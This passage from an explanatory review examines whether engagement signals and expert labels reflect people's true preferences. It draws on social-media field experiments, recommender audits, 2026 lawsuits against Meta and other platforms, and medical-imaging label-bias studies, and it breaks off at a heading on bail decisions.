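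This explanation is plausible, but it is based on little data. About 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

If they are right, speed is not the problem here. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping "like", yet replies were the worse guide to people's values. Someone who argues with a post may know exactly what they are doing, and the mistake is to treat their reply as a request for similar posts. This is an example of the inversion problem, but it need not involve a cognitive bias. Simply giving more weight to slower, more effortful actions would make the problem worse.

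### TikTok and Instagram

It is harder to check whether TikTok's feed matches what people want, because many researchers audit it with automated accounts, which have no preferences. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching videos for longer changed an automated account's feed more than following their creators did. This fits the concern about automatic behaviour, but the audit cannot show whether a human viewer would have objected to the resulting feed. It also found that earlier audits of TikTok were difficult to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. The Facebook data from 2020 and the Twitter data from 2023 may also be out of date.

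Two audits from 2026 have similar limits. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses automated accounts to study how much TikTok's controls change the feed, after users complained that "Not interested" did not work. The paper notes that a measurable change may still fall short of what users expect. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* adds a survey of 1,008 users, who reported whether their feeds had become more Republican or Democratic and whether they saw more political content they agreed with. Agreeing with a post is not the same as wanting to see it, as Twitter's users showed when they wanted some political tweets and not others.

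A German project, described in conference notes on snurb.info, compared what TikTok and Instagram make visible with what young users prefer. The researchers analysed some 32,000 posts by 1,900 political accounts and showed about 1,000 people a selection from 1,100 of the videos. Because participants saw this selection and not their own feeds, the study can show whether the platforms favour the kinds of video that young people like in general, but not whether a particular person's feed gives that person what they want.

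## Field experiments on overuse and on feed ranking

Audits compare a feed with what users say they want, but they rarely record whether people follow their own plans. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) compared plans with behaviour among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, over four months in 2006. Each customer kept an ordered list of films to rent, could have up to three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. The list showed what customers planned to watch, and the order in which they returned the films showed roughly what they watched first.

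To measure how highbrow each film was, the researchers had 145 Americans rate 500 of Quickflix's films as "should" films, with long-term benefits, and as "want" films, with immediate ones. They then used features such as genre and age to predict scores for the other 16,758. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, scored highest. They estimated that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of 17%.

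They also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more highbrow of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less highbrow. Adjusting for film length and differences between customers reduces the gap to 1.3 percentage points. Most reversals therefore had nothing to do with how highbrow the films were. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because some customers had already posted the first film back when the second arrived and so couldn't reverse the order.

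A customer might sensibly keep a documentary at hand for the rare evening that suits it. When the researchers asked 121 people why they had returned films out of order, 31.4% gave this reason, while 64.5% said that the lowbrow film was more appealing when they came to choose. Milkman and colleagues add that the delay shrank as customers gained experience, which they would not expect if it were a sensible strategy. This is only suggestive, because experienced customers may also have become better at guessing which evenings would suit a documentary.

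The bias was small, and the data do not show that anyone regretted the action film. But a rental service that treated quick returns as a sign of enthusiasm would have learned to recommend action films more often than its customers' own lists justified.

### Payments and time limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for the same conflict in phone use, and designed two treatments to separate habit from self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. It ran from March to July 2020, and the final analysis included 1,933 people.

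For three weeks, a random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. They knew about the offer three weeks in advance. Separately, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most of these participants either had to wait before extending the limit or could not extend it at all.

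The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, the people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. They were no longer being paid to use the apps less, so the remaining difference came from having used them less before. This is evidence of habit, but habitual use is not necessarily a mistake. People may return to an app because they have learned to use it well or have made friends there.

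The time limits tested for self-control problems. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in place three to six weeks after the last survey. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

These results fit poorly with the theory of rational addiction, in which heavy users follow one consistent plan and so don't need limits. Participants also predicted quite accurately that using the apps less would make them want the apps less later. If they had acted on this knowledge, as the theory assumes, they would have started cutting down before the payment began, to make the paid weeks easier. They cut down beforehand by only about 12% as much as the theory predicts.

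They also foresaw only part of their own temptation. People who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate that participants underestimated the strength of temptation by about a quarter. This matters because, in the mathematical models of self-control, users with perfect foresight never do worse by opening an app than by staying away.

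### How 22 minutes became 48

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the time limits, because it includes the habits that extra use creates over time. In the simpler version of the model, a person's daily use x is

x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

Here s is the stock of habit from past use, ζ is how strongly that habit adds to the app's appeal, ξ is the app's appeal apart from habit, p is the price of an hour, and γ is temptation, which affects people when they choose but not when they plan. Eta (η) is a negative number that measures how quickly further hours lose value. After each three-week period, the habit stock becomes ρ(s + x), so a share ρ of both the old stock and the period's use, x, carries over.

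The calculation has four steps:

1. The payment shows how use responds to price. An incentive of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so −η = 2.50/0.93 = 2.68.
2. The limits show the size of the temptation. In their first three weeks they cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. A price of 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so γ is $1.09.
3. The weeks after the payment show the strength of the habit. From the reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes, ρ is 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.3. An extra minute of daily use in one period adds 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.49.
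4. Temptation that never goes away keeps feeding the habit. The 24.3 minutes it adds directly lead to 0.49 times as many again, which lead to 0.49 times as many as that. The total is 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes.

About half of the 48 minutes is therefore an extrapolation. The effect of the limits declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, although the model predicts that it should have grown each week as old habits faded. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people may have lost the motivation to keep strict limits. The 16% reduction is a measured effect of the tool, while the 31% also depends on the model's assumption about how habits build up.

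The calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. They may have removed less, since many people could extend them, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations give a larger share than 31%. But the surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be for people who downloaded it from an app store. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone. If those apps were just as tempting, some of the overuse moved there too.

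Individuals differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed designed as if every user were addicted, or as if every user were content, would therefore be wrong for many of them.

The researchers estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would have given up for the limits. The loss per day is ½ × 0.405 hours × $1.09, or $0.22. The calculation uses half of the $1.09 because the shortfall in value rises from almost nothing for the first tempted minute to the full $1.09 an hour for the last. Over a year, the total for American users is about $20 billion. The brief compares this with estimates that individual platforms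 give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. If these figures are roughly right, the apps leave users better off overall, though less so than they planned.

Effects on well-being were modest. The payment improved an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. The limits improved it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

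### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Other experiments pay people to leave a platform completely. In a study published in 2020, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Once they were free to return, people who had deactivated used Facebook 22% less than the comparison group. They may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they expected, which would mean that their earlier use was partly a mistake. Or they may have lost the habit, which would not by itself mean that their earlier use was a mistake.

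A much larger experiment found smaller effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore deactivated their accounts, which reduced the risk that people would report feeling better merely because they had taken part in a study about quitting.

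Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week off. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not significant at the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. The average of these effects is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

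The effects may have been small partly because, for many participants, the experiment was closer to comparing one set of apps with another than to comparing social media with life without it. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did essentially all of the time freed by leaving Instagram.

Heavy users did not gain detectably more from leaving than light users, although an overuse account might predict that they would. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs a separate test. The results also may not apply to people who would refuse the money. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the experiment.

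Most research of this kind comes from the United States and Western Europe. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan a field experiment across many more countries. They have run pilots with 894 people in three countries.

### Changing the ranking

People can overuse a product that has no trained ranker. The limits that participants set in the phone experiment would have cut their earlier use of web browsers by 10 minutes a day, compared with 20 for Facebook, 8 for YouTube and 6 for Instagram. Some of the browsing surely led to ranked feeds, but a browser itself does not rank anything. Benefits from giving up a product do not show that a feed was to blame either. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a 625-person experiment whose treatment was to stop using AI assistants,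 which have no feed of posts to scroll through.

To measure what a ranker contributes, researchers have to change the ranking and leave the rest of the product alone. Companies have done this by giving a random group of users a feed that is chronological or nearly so. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, collect the main results:

| Platform | Effect of a chronological or nearly chronological feed |
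|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, November 2021 | 38% fewer posts viewed per day |

The Twitter figure is in posts, not minutes, so it does not show that ranking mattered more there. Someone who spends longer reading each post could see far fewer posts in the same time.

These are good estimates of how much a ranker increases use, but they do not separate the extra use people wanted from the extra use they did not. Suppose Mira plans to spend 40 minutes a day on a chronological feed and does so. With a ranked feed she spends 50. If she plans to spend 50 because the posts are better, the ranker has served her well. If she still plans to spend 40, it has added 10 minutes of overuse. The companies' figures would be the same in both cases.

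In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more use in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. They call for more research on how to tell the two apart. Measures of satisfaction give only a partial answer so far. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall, so it is unlikely that all the extra time on ranked feeds is unwanted. However, people's ratings of single tweets cannot show whether they would have preferred to stop sooner.

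A seven-week experiment on X in 2023, by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, suggests that a ranker's influence on whom people follow can outlast the ranking. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on some political issues moved to the right. Switching the other way did not move views back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking stopped. An experiment that only turns a ranker off can therefore miss some of its effects.

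George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts and comments became less toxic. A ranker that learns from engagement would therefore tend to keep toxic material in the feed.

Users who spent less time on the platforms may have enjoyed the cleaner feed just as much. People may read a quarrel out of curiosity and gain nothing from it, and the researchers' own survey experiment supports this interpretation. El Malki and colleagues cite a related experiment in which lowering the rank of anti-democratic posts reduced hostility between parties without making the feed worse for users. Designers who adjust feeds to serve other goals can at least test for changes like this one, but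 they would miss them if they judged every change by time spent.

### When people stay because others do

Users may stay on a platform they are unhappy with because everyone else is there, even if they have no self-control problem and their feed is well trained. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Allcott and colleagues explain in their brief that users appear to benefit from the platforms when researchers value each person's account separately. The benefit becomes a loss once researchers count the harm to people who are not on a platform and miss out on what their friends are doing.

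An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose using an app makes a student $30 a month worse off than if the app did not exist, perhaps because of the time it takes and the social comparisons. Being the only one of her friends without it would make her $50 worse off by the same measure. She will therefore not quit for less than $20 a month, so a standard study would record the app as worth $20 to her. But she would pay up to $30 a month for the app to disappear for everyone.

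The student in this example makes no mistake, because on reflection she would still choose to use the app while all her friends are on it. A program that infers from her behaviour that she would rather stay than be the only one to leave is correct. Better data about her would not help, because she can do better only if she and her friends decide together. An American campaign, Wait Until 8th, applies this idea to smartphones. Parents pledge not to give their children one before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed it.

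Many students seem to recognise the trap. According to Deseret News (2026), the World Happiness Report describes a sample of American college students, most of whom wished that social media platforms did not exist. The report also has a chapter on such traps, Sunstein's *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026). The students' wish alone is ambiguous, because a student who cannot stop scrolling might also want the app to disappear. Wanting payment to leave alone while being willing to pay for everyone to leave does point to a trap. Weak self-control would not by itself produce that reversal, since losing the app removes the same temptation in both cases.

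A trap cannot easily explain the demand for time limits, since someone who is online only to keep up with friends would have little reason to pay for a tool that shuts them out. The trap and self-control problems probably occur together and may make each other worse. If Mira posts late into the night because she cannot stop, her friends miss more by going to bed. The estimate of 48 minutes leaves out such effects between users, so it could understate how much self-control problems add to use across a population.

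Traps also affect how to interpret the small gains from deactivation. Each participant in those experiments left while most of their friends stayed, so missing out offset some of the benefit. A whole school or friendship group that left together might gain considerably more.

Some tests would separate the explanations:

| Test | If self-control is weak whatever the feed | If the ranker makes overuse worse | If people stay because others do |
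|---|---|---|---|
| Offer private time limits | Many people use them | Many use them, but fewer with a chronological feed | Few people use them |
| Pay whole groups of friends to leave, instead of one person | Similar benefit per person | Similar benefit per person | Much larger benefit per person |
| Change the ranking for a whole group | People exceed their plans as before | People exceed their plans by less | Most still wish the app did not exist |

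The most informative experiment would combine all three approaches. Researchers would assign whole groups of friends to a ranked or a chronological feed, offer time limits to a random half of the people in each group, and later pay some groups to leave the app together. Each week they would ask people how long they planned to spend on the app and compare the answers with actual use. The most important result would be the difference between planned and actual minutes under each ranking, which is missing from experiments that report only time spent. Some spillover would be hard to avoid because friendship groups overlap, and assigning groups would require many more people than assigning individuals.

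## What company records and court cases show

Within weeks, a company that runs a feed could compare how long users plan to stay with how long they actually stay. It can give a new ranking to a million randomly chosen users, ask some of them how long they mean to stay, and match their answers to its own logs. Outside researchers have to recruit participants one by one. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 survey answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of 0.02 standard deviations, and the Twitter audit had 806 users.

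Company tests can also run for much longer. Suppose a video app turns off autoplay for 1% of its users. In the first month they watch 6% less, while the share who call their last session time well spent rises from 60% to 63%. After a year they watch only 2% less than everyone else, because fewer of them have quit the app. The company's team will restore autoplay if it decides after a month on watching time alone, but if it waits for the survey and retention figures, it has a harder choice between 2% of viewing and a more satisfied audience.

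Retention and surveys also have problems. People return to an app out of habit or because their friends use it, so retention can be high even among users who wish the app did not exist. A survey that pops up on random visits misses people who have left, and it is 20 times as likely to reach someone who opens the app 20 times a day as someone who opens it once a day.

Few results of this kind become public, and those that do are not a fair sample. Employees leak what troubles them, lawyers look for documents that help their clients, and companies publicise tests that make them look good. If engagement and satisfaction diverged in 20 of a company's 1,000 tests, a leak of only those 20 would make the problem seem common, while a company blog could draw all its examples from the other 980. Leaked and published tests therefore cannot show how often engagement is a misleading measure. They are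 much better evidence of what a company knew, because one clear document may be enough. TikTok's internal document, for example, shows that the company had a goal, long-term user value, that its formula did not measure.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawsuits can reveal records that companies would rather keep private, and people often treat the resulting legal findings as scientific. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind, brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, or KGM. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health struggles. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended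 another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which they argued could lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so a case about autoplay is safer than one about which videos the platform recommended. Because the lawyers had this legal reason to emphasize autoplay, their emphasis is weak evidence that it does more harm than ranking.

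"Less intentional" use is close to what psychologists mean by automaticity. If Kaley's lawyers are right about autoplay, watching time is a poor record of what viewers want, and a ranker trained on it will misjudge what they want. But the jury did not have to decide anything about training data. It could have reached the same verdict whether the companies had misread Kaley's behaviour or had understood it and wanted the extra minutes.

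The verdict also doesn't show how the apps affect users in general. In California, the jury needs only to find it more likely than not that something was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a trivial cause but not necessarily the only one. Suppose a design lowers the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average loss would be 0.02 standard deviations, about half the effect of leaving Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment. Even that effect was too small to pass the researchers' test of significance with 15,585 users. A jury could therefore be right about one of the 2% while an experiment correctly found almost no average effect. Kaley's case was also a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth, and she was not picked at random from the apps' users.

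Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, a new trial in early June. She also refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within a week. Appeal courts mostly review legal errors, so a win for the companies under Section 230 would not change the strength of the evidence on autoplay.

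### New Mexico's remedy

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August that year, a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, and the rest is for prevention, screening, referrals and oversight. Meta said it would appeal.

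The judge found that Meta had deliberately used autoplay, notifications, endless feeds and recommended content to try to lengthen people's sessions, especially teenagers'. Because this finding includes recommendations, it bears more directly on trained rankers than the emphasis on autoplay in Los Angeles. It doesn't settle whether Meta misread its users or exploited them, which depends on what Meta's own research found about them and what the company did next. After the ruling, Torrez made the stronger accusation that Meta knew its products put children at risk and refused to change course.

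The $567 million pays for services, so the total depends on what New Mexico needs to spend on them. The judge also found that the platforms contributed to child sexual exploitation, which other people commit and which does not depend on a teenager's self-control. For both reasons, the amount is not an estimate of the harm that biased choices cause.

Meta must also adopt teen safety measures over five years, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. It is less certain how much these measures will change the feed. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a local site's account that relies partly on CNBC, reports that concerns about Section 230 and free speech kept the judge from ordering changes to the algorithms. If that is right, Meta must pay for harm its recommendations contributed to but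 can keep ranking posts as before.

### The trials of August and October

A larger case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to have their federal claims heard. The trial was due to last into October but ended after eight days in a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, which the judge approved the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The deal covers 48 states, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement contains no finding about how its products affect people.

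Its terms are more informative, because they will change what millions of teenagers see. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
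- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

The night block and the limit on notifications fit the account of self-control problems fairly well. The night block applies at hours when people's plans tend to fail, and the notification limit reduces cues that can start an unplanned session. Hiding like counts has more to do with social comparison. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, adults chose their own limits, which showed that they wanted them. Here the company sets the daily limit and a parent decides whether to keep it, so its use will be better evidence of what parents want than of what teenagers want.

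Only the last term removes the trained ranker, and only for teenagers who ask. If defaults matter here as much as they did in retirement saving, most teenagers will keep the personalised feed. Infinite scroll also stays, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A ranker can therefore still learn from much the same behaviour as before for two hours a day.

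Teenagers may also spend the freed time on other apps, as most people did when they left Facebook for an experiment. The settlement partly accounts for this by making about $5 billion of the total depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms and comparable payments. If they accept, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Similarly, in Ichihashi and Kim's model, a company with rivals has less to gain from restraint than a monopolist, because the rivals take the attention it gives up.

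Only people under eighteen will have the default limits, but those a few weeks short of their eighteenth birthday are much like those a few weeks past it. Comparing the two groups' sleep, total screen time and satisfaction would therefore give a good estimate of what the limits do, provided that Meta identifies ages accurately. Meta has a year to reach set levels of accuracy. An independent auditor will see Meta's raw data and internal documents, which is more access than outside researchers usually get. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

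A second Los Angeles bellwether trial, over features that included endless scrolling, got only as far as jury selection in October. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled on 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November. According to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and TikTok had also resolved the claims against them. Companies settle both weak and strong cases to save costs or avoid publicity, so these settlements are poor evidence of whether the claims were valid. Claims by other individuals and by school districts continue.

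### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Most coverage of these cases calls the harm addiction. The California Attorney General's announcement uses the terms "compulsive use" and "excessive use", which are easier to defend because neither the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, nor the World Health Organization's manual has an entry for social media. The DSM-5 lists gambling as its only behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's manual also lists gaming.

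Critics of the addiction premise can also point to the field experiments, in which people cut their use sharply or left a platform for weeks when paid to. Those who left felt only slightly better, whether they had been heavy or light users. Where heavy use and depression occur together, the depression may have come first. Kaley herself said that the apps had worsened her struggles, so other causes may have contributed.

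The plaintiffs have a reasonable answer to much of this. Responding to money does not rule out addiction, since clinics that pay drug users to stay off drugs often succeed. The experiments studied adults, while the lawsuits concern people who started as children. The people least able to stop are also probably the least likely to sign up for a study that requires stopping. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether negligence contributed to Kaley's harm, which did not require a diagnosis that fits the average user.

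The critics have a stronger case about ordinary users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse varies widely from person to person. Some of the people who overuse most might meet a clinical standard if one existed, but present bias and habit can explain a good deal of overuse in people who are not ill.

Whether feeds are addictive affects which choices a ranker should learn from. Bernheim and Rangel's reasons for setting aside an addict's choices would apply to a teenager's late-night scrolling only if neuroscientists found that feeds affect the brain in a similar way to addictive drugs. A finding of negligence does not provide that evidence.

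## Decision systems trained on expert judgements

A feed learns from the people it serves, but programs that read X-rays, screen job applicants or assess defendants often learn from professionals, so any harm falls on people who made none of the choices in the training data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that learning from professionals poses the same inversion problem. To automate X-ray reading, engineers typically collect images with radiologists' diagnoses, train a program to predict the diagnosis from the image, and test it on new images against other diagnoses by radiologists. But a hospital wants the radiologist's considered opinion, which may differ from what the radiologist writes late in a shift. The test cannot detect the difference, because predictions that repeat the radiologists' mistakes count as correct. Few datasets contain a physical fact to check against, and even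 a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement.

### Baseball umpires

In baseball, if a batter doesn't swing, the umpire should call a strike when the pitch passes through the strike zone, which the rulebook defines as a rectangle. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues reproduce a 2010 chart of umpires' actual calls, in which the zone is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rectangle. A robot umpire trained on these calls would learn the oval.

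Trained on many calls, the robot would also be more consistent than the umpires it learned from. It would avoid their occasional mistakes but always make the mistakes they usually make. Suppose umpires correctly call a strike on 80% of pitches through one part of the rectangle but on only 30% of those through a corner. A program that always makes the more common call would get every pitch right in the first area and every pitch wrong in the corner.

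### Random and systematic error

Experts' random errors mostly cancel over many labels, as misclicks do in a feed, but a bias they share does not. If the random errors are independent and typically about 10 points in size, averaging 10,000 labels reduces the random error in the average to about 0.1 points but leaves a shared bias of 2 points unchanged.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how much bias models learn from biased scores. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged b, then trained models on the altered scores. They left gender out of the data, but the models could infer it almost perfectly from the text. By their formula, the bias adds 2b × 0.91 to the gap between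 a model's scores for male and female versions of the same application. When b is 1, the changes add an average of 2 points to the gap between men's and women's scores in the training data, and the models reproduce about 1.8 of those points. When b is 0, the random changes add nothing to the models' gap.

Some of the lapses that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe in radiologists persist more than others when judgements are averaged. Fatigue may make errors as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Suppose rested radiologists report a faint fracture 60% of the time and tired ones 35%, and each group reads half the X-rays. The average is 47.5%, so a program that follows the majority will always miss that fracture, but would have caught it if trained only on rested radiologists' judgements. The program will still catch an obvious fracture that rested radiologists report 98% of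 the time and tired ones 90%. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues knew of no medical algorithm that accounted for fatigue, and datasets typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

Ignoring base rates is more damaging, because experts who share this bias err in the same direction. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a certain shadow appears in 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. Only about 9% of patients with the shadow have the disease (90 of every 981). If radiologists forget how rare the disease is and report it whenever they see the shadow, a program will learn to do the same from their reports, however many it trains on.

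The gambler's fallacy leads a radiologist who has just seen several healthy patients to feel that a sick one is due. This bias may do little damage to a program trained on radiologists' judgements, although Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues include it among the biases that such a program would automate. Earlier patients' X-rays are normally unrelated to the current one, so the fallacy makes radiologists overestimate the chance of disease in some images and underestimate it in similar ones. A program given only the image will mostly average out these errors.

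### Knee pain

To learn what experts' labels leave out, researchers need a measure that does not come from the experts. For knee X-rays, they can ask patients how much their knees hurt. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues, who used 36,369 observations of 4,172 Americans with osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Radiologists had graded each knee's damage from 0 to 4, and patients had answered a pain questionnaire scored out of 100. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

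The researchers trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They also had it predict the radiologists' grades, to steer it toward medically meaningful features. They then tested how much of the racial gap remained among patients with equally severe damage, using 1,295 patients whom the network had not seen:

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain (points) | Share of gap explained (95% interval) |
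|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the grades missed, and these signs were more common in Black patients. The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, and a version trained without any Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. These results suggest that the network had not just learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them. Versions trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, so the choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label.

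Patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a new knee. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, which would make them candidates for surgery. If doctors used the network's predictions instead, and classed the same total number of knees as severe, the figure would be 22%. This calculation is speculative, since nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network also accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

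Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of clinicians' implicit biases. Pierson's team suggests the grading scale as another possible cause, because doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations. An unprejudiced radiologist who applied the scale perfectly would still miss whatever it leaves out. The study is good evidence that the experts' labels were incomplete, but not that a cognitive bias was the cause.

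The grades are also hard to reproduce. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees regrade 50 X-rays from the same public collection. Before they discussed the images, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their final grades moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none the other way, which hints that the original graders systematically missed disease. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the new graders may simply have been stricter.

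Baltay and colleagues also had 51 high-school students read the images with and without an AI assistant that had learned from the original labels. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against those labels. When the answers were scored against the new readers' judgements, on the 27 images those readers considered clear-cut, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. Part of the apparent benefit may have come from students agreeing with mistakes the assistant had learned from the original labels.

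### Prostate scans

A more direct test is to train the same program on different labels for the same images. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, using MRI scans of 75 men who later had their prostates removed. Radiologists made one set of labels by outlining suspicious areas on the scans. Pathologists or a pathology program made the other sets from slices of the removed tissue. The radiologists missed some cancers, and the areas they outlined had only about 68% of the volume that pathology showed.

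The researchers trained four types of neural network on each set. Those trained on the radiologists' labels did worse on new patients. In testing, every network had only the scans as input, so at least some of what the radiologists missed must have been visible there. Other tumours barely show up on MRI, and a radiologist can miss one without any lapse of judgement. The study was a small pilot at one hospital, and since it used pathology as the standard, networks trained on pathology had some advantage. It also can't show whether inattention, habit or training caused the misses.

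### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

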